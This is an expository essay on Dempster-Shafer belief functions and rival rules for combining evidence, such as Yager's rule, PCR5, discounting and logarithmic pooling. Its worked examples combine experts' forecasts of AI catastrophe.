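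Shafer pointed out that sets of probabilities also violate the sandwich principle. After White's toss, for instance, the lowest probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0 whichever side shows. Shafer added that the principle is compelling only when we know in advance what we might learn and under what conditions.

Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, answered that sets obey a weaker version of the principle, in which the range before the evidence always lies between the lowest and highest values that could follow it. In White's example, 0.5 lies between 0 and 1, and each probability function in the set obeys the full principle. Belief functions fail even the weaker version, because the boxer's range before the witness speaks is 0 to 1, which does not fit inside a range that contains only 1/2.

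The two also disagreed about when Dempster's rule applies. In one puzzle, one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, has been chosen at random to be executed. Art persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will be released. Whichever name Art hears, Dempster's rule raises the Belief that Art will die from 1/3 to 1/2. Shafer called this a misuse of the rule because the guard's answer is biased, since he would never name Art. Pearl then imagined 1,000 guards, asked separately, who all name Bob. Common sense suggests that they couldn't name Carl because he is the one who will die. A method that uses only the fact that Bob is safe leaves out this clue, so its result for Art stays at 1/2.

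Shafer's defense depends on distinguishing two kinds of evidence. In Betty's case, the probability describes how reliable the evidence is, and what the evidence establishes changes from one occasion to the next. In the prisoners' case, the probability describes the event itself. Shafer thought Dempster's rule much safer for the first kind. Pearl found the distinction hard to define or test. The two coins suggest why, because the calculation is the same for both even though only White's resembles Shafer's first kind. White's coin works like a random code, where heads means "believe what you see" and tails means "believe the opposite", while Gelman's is an ordinary coin.

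Shafer's reply answers the objection that Belief is a bad estimate of a probability, because Belief was never meant to be one. It helps Smith less, who wants Belief to be a person's actual degree of belief, because a person with a Belief of 0 that they will win a bet on a fair coin fails to account for something they know.

### Starting from near-total ignorance about AI

Suppose someone starts with Lohn's triplet, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and reads an argument that catastrophe is certain. They judge that the argument has a 60% chance of being sound and is otherwise worthless as evidence. That evidence has the triplet [0.6, 0, 0.4], and combining the two gives about [0.600, 0.001, 0.399], so the reader's new opinion is almost the same as their judgment of the argument.

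With a set of probabilities, the starting range is 0.001 to 0.997. If the argument counts as independent evidence with the same Plausibilities, it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the new range is 0.0025 to 0.9988. The reader has learned almost nothing and would need much more evidence to narrow the range enough to be useful. DiGiovanni (2025) suggests in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people with such indeterminate beliefs might have to accept being clueless about how their decisions affect the long-term future.

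Leaving out the extremes helps only if a wide range of probabilities is left out. If someone's set covered all the starting estimates in the adversarial collaboration, from one in a billion to 65%, evidence as strong as ten results from White's chemical test would raise the lower end only to 78%. No study of AI is likely to provide evidence nearly that strong.

Belief functions let a nearly ignorant person learn quickly, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst records the first piece of evidence. If an expert says 25% and the analyst records it as [0.25, 0.75, 0], combining it with Lohn's triplet leaves no ignorance. This happens whenever one source has all its mass on single outcomes, as it did with the boxer. If the analyst instead records [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], which also gives 25% under Lohn's formula, about 0.6 of the mass remains as ignorance after the combination.

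The analyst therefore has to ask what would follow if the expert's reasoning failed. If the failure of an argument for catastrophe would be no evidence either way, the argument's leftover mass belongs to ignorance, as with the detective's bug. The mass belongs on "no catastrophe" only if the failure would show that AI is safe, and few arguments about AI are like that. The analyst should also ask how the evidence came to be reported, since safety researchers who publish only their alarming results would be as misleading as a guard who never clears Art.

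## What happens when Dempster's rule combines experts who disagree?

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. When the sources are experts who disagree about AI, the rule can produce a Belief in catastrophe lower than either expert's, or certainty of an outcome that both thought unlikely. Critics have blamed the rule for such results since 1979, while its defenders usually attribute them to the numbers that analysts put into it.

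### The rule, step by step

Multiply every mass from one source by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the outcomes that the two sets have in common. If the sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, and the sum of all such products is K. Then divide the remaining products by 1 − K, so that the masses sum to one again. For any non-empty set A,

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap D = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(D), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap D = \emptyset} m_1(B)\, m_2(D).$$

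Lohn applies the rule to two imaginary experts. Expert A is 15% confident in catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. If neither leaves any mass on ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and there are four products to work out:

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.03 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.12 | Conflict |
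| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.17 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.8 | 0.68 | No catastrophe |

The conflict K is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dividing 0.03 and 0.68 by 0.71 gives the triplet [0.042, 0.958, 0].

Lohn's courtroom example helps explain the division. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There was only one killer, so the witnesses can't both be reliable, and the rule discards the 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 assigned to that case. This leaves 0.2 for the case where only Mrs. Peacock is reliable, 0.15 for only Miss Scarlett and 0.05 for neither. Dividing each by their total, 0.4, gives a Belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did, with 0.125 left as ignorance. A Bayesian who learns that some combination of events didn't happen rescales the remaining probabilities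 in the same way.

### Why the answer can be lower than both experts'

Dempster's rule combines the 15% and 20% given by Lohn's experts into 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. The drop is larger for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose initial medians were 25% and 0.1%. If neither group assigns any mass to ignorance, these become [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0]. The product for catastrophe is 0.00025, the product for no catastrophe is about 0.749, and the conflict K is about 0.25. Dividing the product for catastrophe by 1 − K gives a combined Belief in catastrophe of about 0.0003, roughly a third of the skeptics' median.

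When the experts express no ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds. Odds of 1:3 and 1:999 become 1:2,997. Any probability below one half pulls the result down, so the rule treats an expert who says 25% as having found evidence against catastrophe. If ten experts all said 15%, the combined probability would be about 3 in 100 million.

This makes sense if the experts would all have said 50% before they looked at any evidence. Lohn defends the 4.2% by arguing that if two experts independently provide evidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure should be low. But few people start from 50% on a question like this. The two experts described earlier each rose from 5% to 20% after studying separate evidence, so their combined estimate should be about 54%. Dempster's rule gives 5.9% when each expert's estimate is entered as [0.2, 0.8, 0].

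The rule goes wrong here because each expert's 20% already includes the low starting point, so multiplying the two counts it twice. The Bayesian formula takes one copy out:

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{odds}_1 \times \text{odds}_2}{\text{starting odds}}.$$

If the concerned group and the skeptics had both started from 1%, the combined probability would be 3.2%. If both had started from 0.1%, the skeptics' estimate would not have changed since, and the combined probability would be 25%.

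Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, object for this reason to calling Dempster's rule a generalization of Bayesian inference. The two methods agree only if the prior probabilities are uniform or absent, and in most practical cases they are neither. A defender can answer that a prior opinion is one more piece of evidence, which the analyst should enter once, and that an expert's triplet should contain only what the expert's own evidence adds. This works. Each expert who went from 5% to 20% has evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75, which corresponds to the triplet [0.826, 0.174, 0]. Combining two of these with a prior of [0.05, 0.95, 0] gives the correct 54%. But the analyst then has to enter 0.826 for an expert who said "20%", which requires knowing the expert's starting probability, and surveys of AI experts rarely collect it.

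K is also a poor measure of how much experts disagree. It is 0.25 for the concerned group and the skeptics, whose probabilities differ 250-fold, and 0.29 for Lohn's two experts, who nearly agree. Two experts who both say 50% have a K of 0.5.

### Zadeh's paradox

The best-known objection to the rule comes from a 1979 memo by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the version that Dezert and his coauthors use, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumor. One doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a tumor. The other puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a tumor. Each doctor gives zero to the other's preferred diagnosis, so the only product of their masses that doesn't count as conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for the tumor. The conflict K is 0.99, and dividing 0.01 by 1 − K gives the tumor a mass of 1. The rule makes a tumor certain even though both doctors thought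 it unlikely, and it would do the same if each had given the tumor one chance in a million.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the frame has three outcomes: a catastrophe from loss of control over AI, a catastrophe from deliberate misuse of AI, and no catastrophe. The outcomes of a frame have to exclude each other, so only the first catastrophe counts. An expert on loss of control puts 0.9 on that outcome and 0.1 on no catastrophe. An expert on misuse puts 0.9 on misuse and 0.1 on no catastrophe. Both experts consider a catastrophe very likely, yet Dempster's rule returns a Belief of 1 that there won't be one.

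If the analyst merges the two kinds of catastrophe before combining, the entry for both experts is [0.9, 0.1, 0]. The products are then 0.81 for catastrophe and 0.01 for no catastrophe, and K is 0.18. The combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, compared with 0 when the two kinds are listed separately.

Merging the different kinds of catastrophe into one outcome conflicts with one of the theory's own conditions, even though it looks like the obvious remedy. Shafer requires a frame detailed enough to show how the bodies of evidence bear on each other, and illustrates this with a burglary. One clue suggests an inside job and another suggests that the burglar was tall. The clues seem unrelated, but if an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the frame must also cover whether there was a stool. The relevant detail for the two AI experts is that they expect different kinds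 of catastrophe. Merging removes that detail, so two predictions that can't both be right are counted as confirming each other.

### Is the fault in the inputs?

Defenders of the rule point out that each doctor gave one diagnosis a plausibility of zero. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, notes that this rules the diagnosis out completely. If both doctors are fully reliable and their evidence is independent, one has excluded concussion, the other has excluded meningitis, and only the tumor is left. A Bayesian would have to agree, because if one flawless test rules out meningitis and another rules out concussion, the patient has a tumor, however rare tumors are.

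Real doctors seldom mean to rule anything out so firmly. Daniel therefore softens Zadeh's original figures of 0.99 and 0.01. One doctor now assigns 0.10 to the whole frame, and the other assigns 0.14 to the whole frame and 0.05 to the pair {meningitis, tumor}. Dempster's rule then gives 0.55 to concussion, 0.35 to meningitis and only 0.013 to the tumor.

The AI experts' numbers may also not match what they think. Someone who studies loss of control and is 90% sure it will happen may have no view on misuse. The other 0.1 means "something other than loss of control" and belongs on the pair {misuse, no catastrophe}. Likewise, the misuse expert's 0.1 belongs on {loss of control, no catastrophe}. With this change, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 to loss of control, 0.47 to misuse and 0.05 to no catastrophe. Belief in some kind of catastrophe rises from 0 to 0.95.

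The computer scientist Rolf Haenni defended the rule similarly in 2005, arguing that Zadeh's result comes from a bad model of the doctors. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, works through a remodeled version that still uses Dempster's rule. Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumor has about 0.02. Assuming only that at least one of the doctors has the right diagnosis gives the same figures.

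### Or in the rule?

Critics reply that the rule can give bad results even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe a case in which one source completely overrules another. In AI terms, suppose a pessimist is sure there will be a catastrophe and puts 0.6 on loss of control and 0.4 on the pair {loss of control, misuse}. An optimist puts 0.7 on no catastrophe, 0.2 on the same pair and 0.1 on the whole frame. The rule returns the pessimist's original numbers, 0.6 and 0.4. It would do the same if the optimist had put 0.99 on no catastrophe, or 0.05, so the level of conflict makes no difference to the result.

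This happens because the pessimist gives "no catastrophe" a Plausibility of zero, and any product that includes zero is zero. Tchamova and Dezert anticipate the defense that anyone who fully trusts the pessimist must drop "no catastrophe" from the frame. They answer that the pessimist has only part of the evidence, so "impossible" can only mean impossible given that part. They also ask why one source should overrule the other if both are equally reliable.

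The objection is a fair warning, but it applies to probability too, since a Bayesian who gives an outcome a probability of zero can never revise it either. The usual advice is to avoid zeros unless one means them, but it can be hard to tell whether an expert does. Yann LeCun's estimate is effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99%. Combining the two gives 0 if an analyst writes LeCun's estimate as 0, but about 1% if the analyst writes it as 0.01%. No survey could tell us which of these LeCun meant. If one expert says 0 and another says 1, the rule has no answer, because the conflict K is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, show that the same thing happens with any number of experts who put all their mass on single outcomes, if every outcome gets zero from at least one of them.

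Dezert, Tchamova and Han also designed an electronic circuit to test the rule. It has three lights, one for each diagnosis, and two branches, one for each doctor. The first branch alone sends nine times as much current through the meningitis light as through the tumor light, and none through the concussion light. The second does the same with the meningitis and concussion lights swapped. In a simulation with both branches on, 45% of the current went through the meningitis light, 45% through the concussion light and 10% through the tumor light. They conclude that nature does not combine evidence by Dempster's rule.

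The experiment shows only that currents add up. Two branches that feed the same lights will produce an average, whatever the correct way to combine medical opinions may be. Other physical systems multiply. If a filter that lets through 90% of red light, no green and 10% of blue is placed in front of one that lets through no red, 90% of green and 10% of blue, only blue light comes out, which matches the result of Dempster's rule. Averaging suits a case where each doctor has part of the truth, while multiplying suits one where each doctor can exclude possibilities, and we can't determine from the physics which case we are in.

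The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, another critical paper that Dezert coauthored, finds the rule unsuitable for combining evidence in general, but allows that it may apply to a type of situation that nobody has yet clearly identified. Daniel thinks the rule is correct when its assumptions hold fully, but admits that they hold only partly in many real applications. Smets, who spent much of his career developing the theory, warned that using the rule blindly can be "very dangerous indeed", a remark that Pearl quoted.

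Theorists on both sides have tried to specify when evidence can be combined. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, recast the theory in terms of databases, which led to a conjecture that some bodies of evidence can't be combined. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, offered a different database model in which the conjecture does not affect Dempster's rule. Another version of the rule skips the division and leaves K on the empty set, where an analyst can see it. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive that version from a principle of committing to no more than the evidence requires. For the two AI experts, it would assign 0.01 to no catastrophe and 0.99 to contradiction, so a policymaker could at least see that something is wrong.

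Zadeh's example also prompted many replacement rules, such as Yager's, which assigns the conflicting belief mass to ignorance. Researchers still test new rules on such cases. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024), for example, uses one of Dezert's.

### What discounting repairs

Someone who wants to keep Dempster's rule can first discount the experts. Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2009), in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs*, give the standard formula. If α is the reliability of a source, then

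$$m'(A) = \alpha\, m(A) \ \text{ for } A \neq \Omega, \qquad m'(\Omega) = \alpha\, m(\Omega) + 1 - \alpha.$$

An expert on loss of control who is 90% reliable would then have 0.81 on loss of control, 0.09 on no catastrophe and 0.1 on the whole frame. With both AI experts discounted equally, Dempster's rule gives:

| Reliability of each expert | Belief in catastrophe (kinds listed separately) | Belief in no catastrophe (kinds listed separately) | Belief in catastrophe (kinds merged) |
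|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Slightly doubting both experts removes the paradox. If we treat each as 90% reliable, the combined opinion is that a catastrophe is likely but its kind is uncertain, which is what most people would conclude from hearing them. It also matters much less whether we keep the kinds of catastrophe separate or merge them, though merging still raises the Belief in catastrophe from 0.82 to 0.96.

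The table also shows that the result is sensitive to small changes in reliability near 100%. Belief in catastrophe is 0.60 if the experts are 99% reliable and 0.15 if they are 99.9% reliable. Nobody can estimate an AI forecaster's reliability that precisely. This may not matter much in practice, because nobody should consider such a forecaster even 99% reliable.

Discounting can also keep the combined Belief from falling below both experts'. With 90% reliability, the concerned group and the skeptics have Beliefs of 0.225 and 0.0009, and the combined Belief is 0.029, nearly ninety times the figure without discounting. Trusting both groups less raises the combined Belief in catastrophe because the skeptics can no longer cancel almost all of the concerned group's Belief. The same happens when Lohn treats two experts as 30% reliable, which lowers their Beliefs to 0.045 and 0.06 but gives a combined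 triplet of [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Discounting raises their combined Belief from 0.042 to 0.078, and Plausibility from 0.042 to 0.58.

The pessimist can no longer overrule the optimist either. If the pessimist is 90% reliable and the optimist's masses are unchanged, the combined Belief in no catastrophe rises from 0 to 0.19.

However, discounting doesn't correct for the experts' starting points. The two experts who went from 5% to 20% should produce a combined 54%. At 90% reliability, each has a Belief of 0.18, but Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of only 0.09 and a Plausibility of 0.11. At 30% reliability, the Plausibility rises to 0.59, so the range includes 54%, but only because discounting has moved most of the experts' evidence to ignorance.

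### Ten experts who have read the same papers

Experts can also mislead the rule by agreeing. Suppose each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Two such experts never contradict each other, so K is zero and there is nothing to rescale. The only way for catastrophe to get no support is for every expert's evidence to fail, so n experts produce a Belief of

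$$1 - 0.85^n.$$

If each expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe and leaves the other 0.85 uncommitted, Dempster's rule reduces to Hooper's rule for independent witnesses. The combined belief in catastrophe is 0.28 for two experts, 0.80 for ten and 0.96 for twenty. If the analyst had instead counted each expert's 0.85 as evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief for the same ten experts would have been 3 in 100 million.

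The 0.80 is reasonable if the ten experts have ten separate reasons for concern. If they have all read the same papers and have nothing to add, there is only one reason, and the Belief should stay at 0.15 however many experts the analyst asks. The formula gives 0.80 in both cases, and a warning based on K wouldn't help because K is zero in both. Discounting lowers the Belief, but it still rises as experts are added. If each expert is treated as 30% reliable, ten of them produce a Belief of 0.37 and fifty produce 0.90, and surveys of AI experts often have more than a hundred respondents.

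Shafer always made independence a condition of Dempster's rule, which is meant for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Lohn recommends a different method for experts who have reviewed the same articles. But it isn't always obvious what counts as distinct. Daniel gives the example of a physician who takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. Both measure the same thing, so a second positive result adds no new argument. An X-ray and a laboratory test can count as independent. Comparing the masses doesn't show whether two sources are independent, since independent sources may happen to give identical masses, and two experts who rely on the same source may interpret it differently.

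In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, Teddy Seidenfeld criticized Shafer for replacing Bayesian updating with Dempster's rule. Bayesians have a mathematical test of whether data are independent, and Seidenfeld considered the lack of one in Dempster's rule a serious weakness. Shafer replied that the test works only once someone has supplied the probabilities, and that choosing them already requires a judgment about independence. Shafer makes a similar point about the three prisoners problem. A Bayesian can show that the guard's answer leaves Art's chance of execution at one third, but only by assuming that the guard picks a name at random when both Bob and Carl are safe.

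Shafer is right that an analyst can't use a formula to find out whether two experts have read the same papers. The Bayesian calculation for the two experts who said 20% couldn't show this either. But an analyst who knows that two experts share some of their evidence still needs a way to allow for the overlap, and Dempster's rule in its basic form doesn't provide one.

One solution is to generalize the rule. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* replaces the products of masses with a joint mass for each pair of sets, which the analyst can choose to reflect how the sources are related. Dempster's rule is the special case where the sources are independent. If Lohn's two experts instead have the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.32. If expert A's evidence is sound only when expert B's is too, the Belief is 0.2, and if the two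 are never sound together, it is 0.35. This range is fairly narrow, but for ten experts who each have a Belief of 0.15, the combined Belief could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

Shafer's own solution was to sort dependent evidence into independent pieces before combining it. He explained this in a paper that an artificial intelligence conference rejected in 1984. For the ten experts, suppose that the published literature supports catastrophe to degree 0.10, and that each expert also has private evidence that supports it to degree 0.056. Together these give each expert a Belief of 0.15, as before. The analyst now enters the literature once and the private evidence ten times:

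$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 0.49.$$

The Belief is well below the 0.80 we get by treating the experts as independent and well above the 0.15 we get by treating them as copies of one another. To do this with real experts, an analyst would have to ask what each had read and what each knew that the others didn't, then judge how strongly the shared papers alone support catastrophe.

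## Do the rival combination rules do better?

Sorting evidence into independent pieces takes information that analysts seldom have, and many researchers have tried changing the rule instead. Most of their rules begin like Dempster's, by multiplying the masses from two sources, and differ in what they do with the conflict K. Smarandache and Dezert, in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, give a formula that covers all of these:

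$$m(A) = m_\cap(A) + w(A)\,K.$$

Here m∩(A) is the sum of the products that go to A, and the weights w(A) sum to one. Dempster's rule divides K among the sets in proportion to m∩(A). Other weights give other rules, so there are infinitely many rules.

### What each rule does with the conflict

Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass, K, to the whole frame, where it counts as ignorance. For the concerned group's [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the skeptics' [0.001, 0.999, 0], K is 0.2505, and the combined triplet is [0.00025, 0.74925, 0.2505]. Belief in catastrophe is about as low as under Dempster's rule, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.251 instead of 0.0003. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may be the better choice when experts disagree because each is partly ignorant.

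Smets's rule leaves K on the empty set. For the same two groups, the Belief and Plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.00025, and 0.2505 of the mass supports neither outcome. That mass can be interpreted as the possibility that none of the listed outcomes is true.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that both experts are right where their claims are compatible, and that at least one is right where their claims contradict each other. Their rule therefore assigns the product of the masses on two contradictory claims to the union of those claims. With only two outcomes, the union is the whole frame, so the result is the same as Yager's. With more outcomes, it can be much more informative. For example, the expert on loss of control and the expert on misuse each put 0.9 on their own kind of catastrophe and 0.1 on no catastrophe. The product of the two 0.9s, 0.81, goes to {loss of control, misuse},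 so Belief in some kind of catastrophe is 0.81, compared with 0 under Yager's rule.

Proportional conflict redistribution divides each conflicting product between the two claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Smarandache and Dezert, in *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, recommend the version known as PCR5. For two triplets, it gives catastrophe a mass of

$$C_1C_2 + C_1I_2 + I_1C_2 + \frac{C_1^2N_2}{C_1+N_2} + \frac{C_2^2N_1}{C_2+N_1}.$$

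The concerned group assigns 0.25 to catastrophe and the skeptics assign 0.999 against it, so the conflict between them is the product, 0.24975. PCR5 divides this conflict in proportion to the two numbers. Catastrophe gets back 0.25/1.249 of it, or about 0.05, which is nearly all of its combined Belief. Smarandache and Dezert consider PCR5 the most exact way to redistribute conflict, but its proportions come from an intuition about fairness, not from an account of how the experts might be wrong.

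Averaging takes the mean of the experts' masses and ignores conflict between them. It suits someone who thinks exactly one of the two groups is right and gives each an even chance. The disjunctive rule assigns every product of masses to the union of the two claims, even when the claims are compatible. According to *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017), an analyst using this rule need only assume that at least one source is reliable.

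The table also includes logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean and is Lohn's choice for experts who have read the same articles. Where the table gives one number, Belief and Plausibility are equal.

| Rule | Catastrophe, from the concerned group and the skeptics | Some kind of catastrophe, from the experts on loss of control and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.00025 (0.2505 on the empty set) | 0 (0.99 on the empty set) |
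| Yager | 0.00025 to 0.251 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.00025 to 0.251 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Disjunctive | 0.00025 to 0.251 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| PCR5 | 0.050 | 0.97 |
| Averaging | 0.1255 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.018 | 0 |

For the concerned group and the skeptics, the highest Belief the rules give is about 500 times the lowest, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the numbers could practically choose the conclusion.

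Much of this spread comes from assigning no mass to ignorance for either group. If the analyst treats each group as only 30% reliable, K falls to 0.02. Dempster's rule, Yager's rule and PCR5 then give Beliefs of 0.054, 0.053 and 0.057, and Plausibilities of 0.55 to 0.57. For Lohn's two imaginary experts at the same reliability, Yager's rule gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516], also close to the result from Dempster's rule.

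The rival rules don't fix the failure to account for experts' starting probabilities. If two experts each moved from 5% to 20% on separate evidence, their combined probability should be 54%. If the analyst enters each as [0.2, 0.8, 0], Yager's rule gives a range of 0.04 to 0.36, PCR5 gives 0.10, and averaging and logarithmic pooling both give 0.20. All of these are too low because none of the formulas includes the 5% starting probability.

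### Order, repetition and total ignorance

Theorists often compare rules by asking whether the order of the experts matters, whether repeating an opinion changes the result, and whether an expert who knows nothing changes it. For an analyst who adds experts one at a time, the answers are:

| Rule | Does order matter? | Does repeating an opinion change the result? | Does an expert with [0, 0, 1] change the result? |
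|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster, Smets | No | Yes | No |
| Yager, Dubois and Prade, PCR5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disjunctive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging, logarithmic pooling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cautious | No | No | No |

The order in which experts are combined can matter a great deal. Suppose an analyst uses Yager's rule on two members of the concerned group, each with [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one skeptic with [0.001, 0.999, 0]. The final Belief in catastrophe is 0.0004 if the skeptic comes last and 0.063 if a member of the concerned group does. The first combination moves the conflicting mass to ignorance, and the second divides that mass according to the last expert's opinion. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying all three experts' masses first and moving the conflicting mass to ignorance only at the end, but this requires keeping everyone's original masses.

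When experts have read the same papers, the test that matters for a combination rule is how it handles repeated opinions. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) holds that if two dependent sources give identical masses, the rule must return those same masses. Averaging does this, and so does the cautious rule, which is meant for evidence that may overlap.

The cautious rule splits each expert's triplet into the two arguments that would produce it under Dempster's rule: one for catastrophe, of strength C/(C + I), and one against it, of strength N/(N + I). It then combines only the strongest argument for catastrophe and the strongest argument against it from among all the experts. This doesn't work if an expert has no ignorance, because both of that expert's arguments then have a strength of 1, so the rule can't handle the concerned group and the skeptics as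 they stand.

If the analyst treats both groups as 90% reliable, their arguments for catastrophe have strengths of 0.69 and 0.01, and their arguments against it have strengths of 0.87 and 0.90. The cautious rule keeps only the stronger argument on each side, because it treats the weaker one as already contained in the stronger. Combining 0.69 with 0.90 gives a Belief of 0.18 in catastrophe and 0.73 in no catastrophe, with 0.08 left uncommitted. Dempster's rule gave a Belief in catastrophe of only 0.029 because it counted the two arguments against catastrophe separately.

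For the ten experts who each have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], the cautious rule gives a combined Belief of 0.15, which is right if they share all their evidence. But if each also has some private evidence, the rule still gives 0.15 instead of 0.49, because it counts the private evidence of only one of the ten.

One test of a combination rule is whether adding an expert who reports total ignorance leaves the result unchanged. Smarandache and Dezert called the failure of their first redistribution rule, PCR1, to pass this test a "severe drawback". PCR5 passes it. Under the disjunctive rule, one ignorant expert makes the combined result total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], because that expert might be the only reliable one. Averaging an ignorant expert with one other expert halves the other's Belief. That is a fault if the aim is to add up evidence, but not if it is to describe what a group thinks,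 because the ignorant expert belongs to the group.

### Logarithmic pooling in Lohn's brief

For probabilities, logarithmic pooling raises each expert's figure to a power, multiplies the results and rescales:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

With two outcomes, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The concerned group's 1:3 and the skeptics' 1:999 combine to about 1:55, or a probability of about 1.8%.

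*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as an advantage that the method gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities, and notes that it has usually done better than averaging on real forecasts. On AI catastrophe, the method gives the most extreme skeptics enormous influence. If the skeptics' figure had been one in a billion, the lowest any of them gave at the start, the average would still be 12.5%, but the pooled probability would fall to 0.002%.

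The main theoretical argument for logarithmic pooling is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling opinions and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. Suppose both groups accept a study that quadruples the odds of catastrophe. Logarithmic pooling gives 6.8% whichever step comes first. Averaging gives 36% if the analyst pools first and 29% if the groups update first. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof by the statistician Christian Genest and colleagues that no other pooling method has this property.

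Lohn describes external Bayesianity as meaning that "the order of combining experts does not matter". That is a different property, and logarithmic pooling lacks it when an analyst repeatedly pools with equal weights. Take two experts who say 25% and one who says 0.1%:

| Order of pooling | Result |
|---|---|
| The two who say 25%, then the one who says 0.1% | 1.8% |
| One of each, then the other who says 25% | 7.2% |
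| All three at once, with equal weights | 4.6% |

When experts are added one at a time, with equal weight given to each side at every step, the last one gets half of the total weight. Lohn compares combining experts A and B before adding C with combining A with C and B with C before joining the two results. Logarithmic pooling and averaging each give the same answer both ways, because C gets half of the weight in both procedures, although Lohn says averaging would not. The comparison would distinguish the two methods if C were evidence that A and B both learned, not a third expert.

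The property also doesn't apply when each source has its own data, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out. This is consistent with Lohn's advice to use pooling only for experts who have seen the same articles.

To pool triplets, Lohn takes the geometric mean of each of the three masses and rescales. The triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] give [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. This result is sensible, but the two experts hardly differed. The method fails when an entry is zero, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. If one expert assigns no mass to ignorance, the third entry, the pooled ignorance is therefore zero, however many other experts report that they know almost nothing. For example, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and [0.25, 0.75, 0] give [0.25, 0.75, 0].

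Lohn's own figures can produce a worse result. The brief gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] as one way to record expert A's 15% and [0.2, 0.8, 0] as one way to record expert B's 20%. Only the mass on catastrophe is above zero in both, so pooling them gives [1, 0, 0], or certain catastrophe.

External Bayesianity also fails for triplets. If the two groups at 90% reliability use Dempster's rule to update on a shared study with the triplet [0.5, 0, 0.5], pooling first gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.13, and updating first gives 0.21. An analyst could restore the property by taking separate geometric means across experts of the ignorance, I, and the two Plausibilities, C + I and N + I, then subtracting the ignorance to recover the masses and rescaling. This works because Dempster's rule multiplies those three quantities. Experts A and B would then have a combined Belief of 0.35 instead of 1, though a single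 expert without ignorance would still reduce the combined ignorance to zero.

### Unforeseen routes to catastrophe

Some theorists use the empty set to represent kinds of catastrophe that an analyst's list leaves out. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, writes that mass on the empty set can come from contradictions in the evidence or represent the belief that a person would have given to outcomes they failed to think of.

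Theorists call a problem "open world" if the truth may lie outside the list of outcomes. In *About Updating* (2013), Smets explains that this changes what new information means. If the list may be incomplete, learning that a catastrophe won't come from misuse is no longer the same as learning that the answer is one of the other listed outcomes.

Smets also argued against rescaling because it can raise a claim's Plausibility when someone learns that another outcome is impossible. Plausibility is supposed to be the most support that the claim could ever get, so learning this should never raise it. Smets admitted that the argument depends on how one defines Plausibility. A Bayesian would accept the rise, since clearing one suspect normally makes the others more likely to be guilty.

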